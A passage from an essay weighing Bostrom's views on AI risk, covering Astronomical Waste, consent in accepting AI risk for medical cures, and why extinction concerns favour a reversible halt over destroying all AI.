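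They can also reject his decision to leave out future people. In *Astronomical Waste* (2003), Bostrom assumed that future lives count as much as present ones. Because humanity might last for millions of years and spread through space, he concluded that lowering the risk of extinction by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than 10 million years. The two articles start from different views about who counts, so they don't contradict each other, but a reader could cite him on either side of the argument.

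Another, more ordinary objection is that a cancer patient may gladly accept a large risk from AI for a cure, but she would also be accepting it on behalf of her neighbors and their children. Most people would not let a surgeon operate on the whole town because a majority of the patients might benefit. Bostrom could reply that refusing the operation also imposes a fate on people who never agreed to it. A long halt would mostly harm the old and the sick, while the benefits would go largely to the young.

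The argument from extinction justifies a halt much better than it justifies destroying all AI. A program that reads mammograms doesn't threaten humanity, so scrapping it would hurt patients without making anyone safer from superintelligence. People can also lift a halt if researchers later learn how to build superintelligence safely. In his work on existential risk, Bostrom counts the permanent stagnation of a civilization as a catastrophe, even if nobody dies. Someone who cares about humanity's distant future therefore has a reason to oppose even a Butlerian Jihad that worked as planned.
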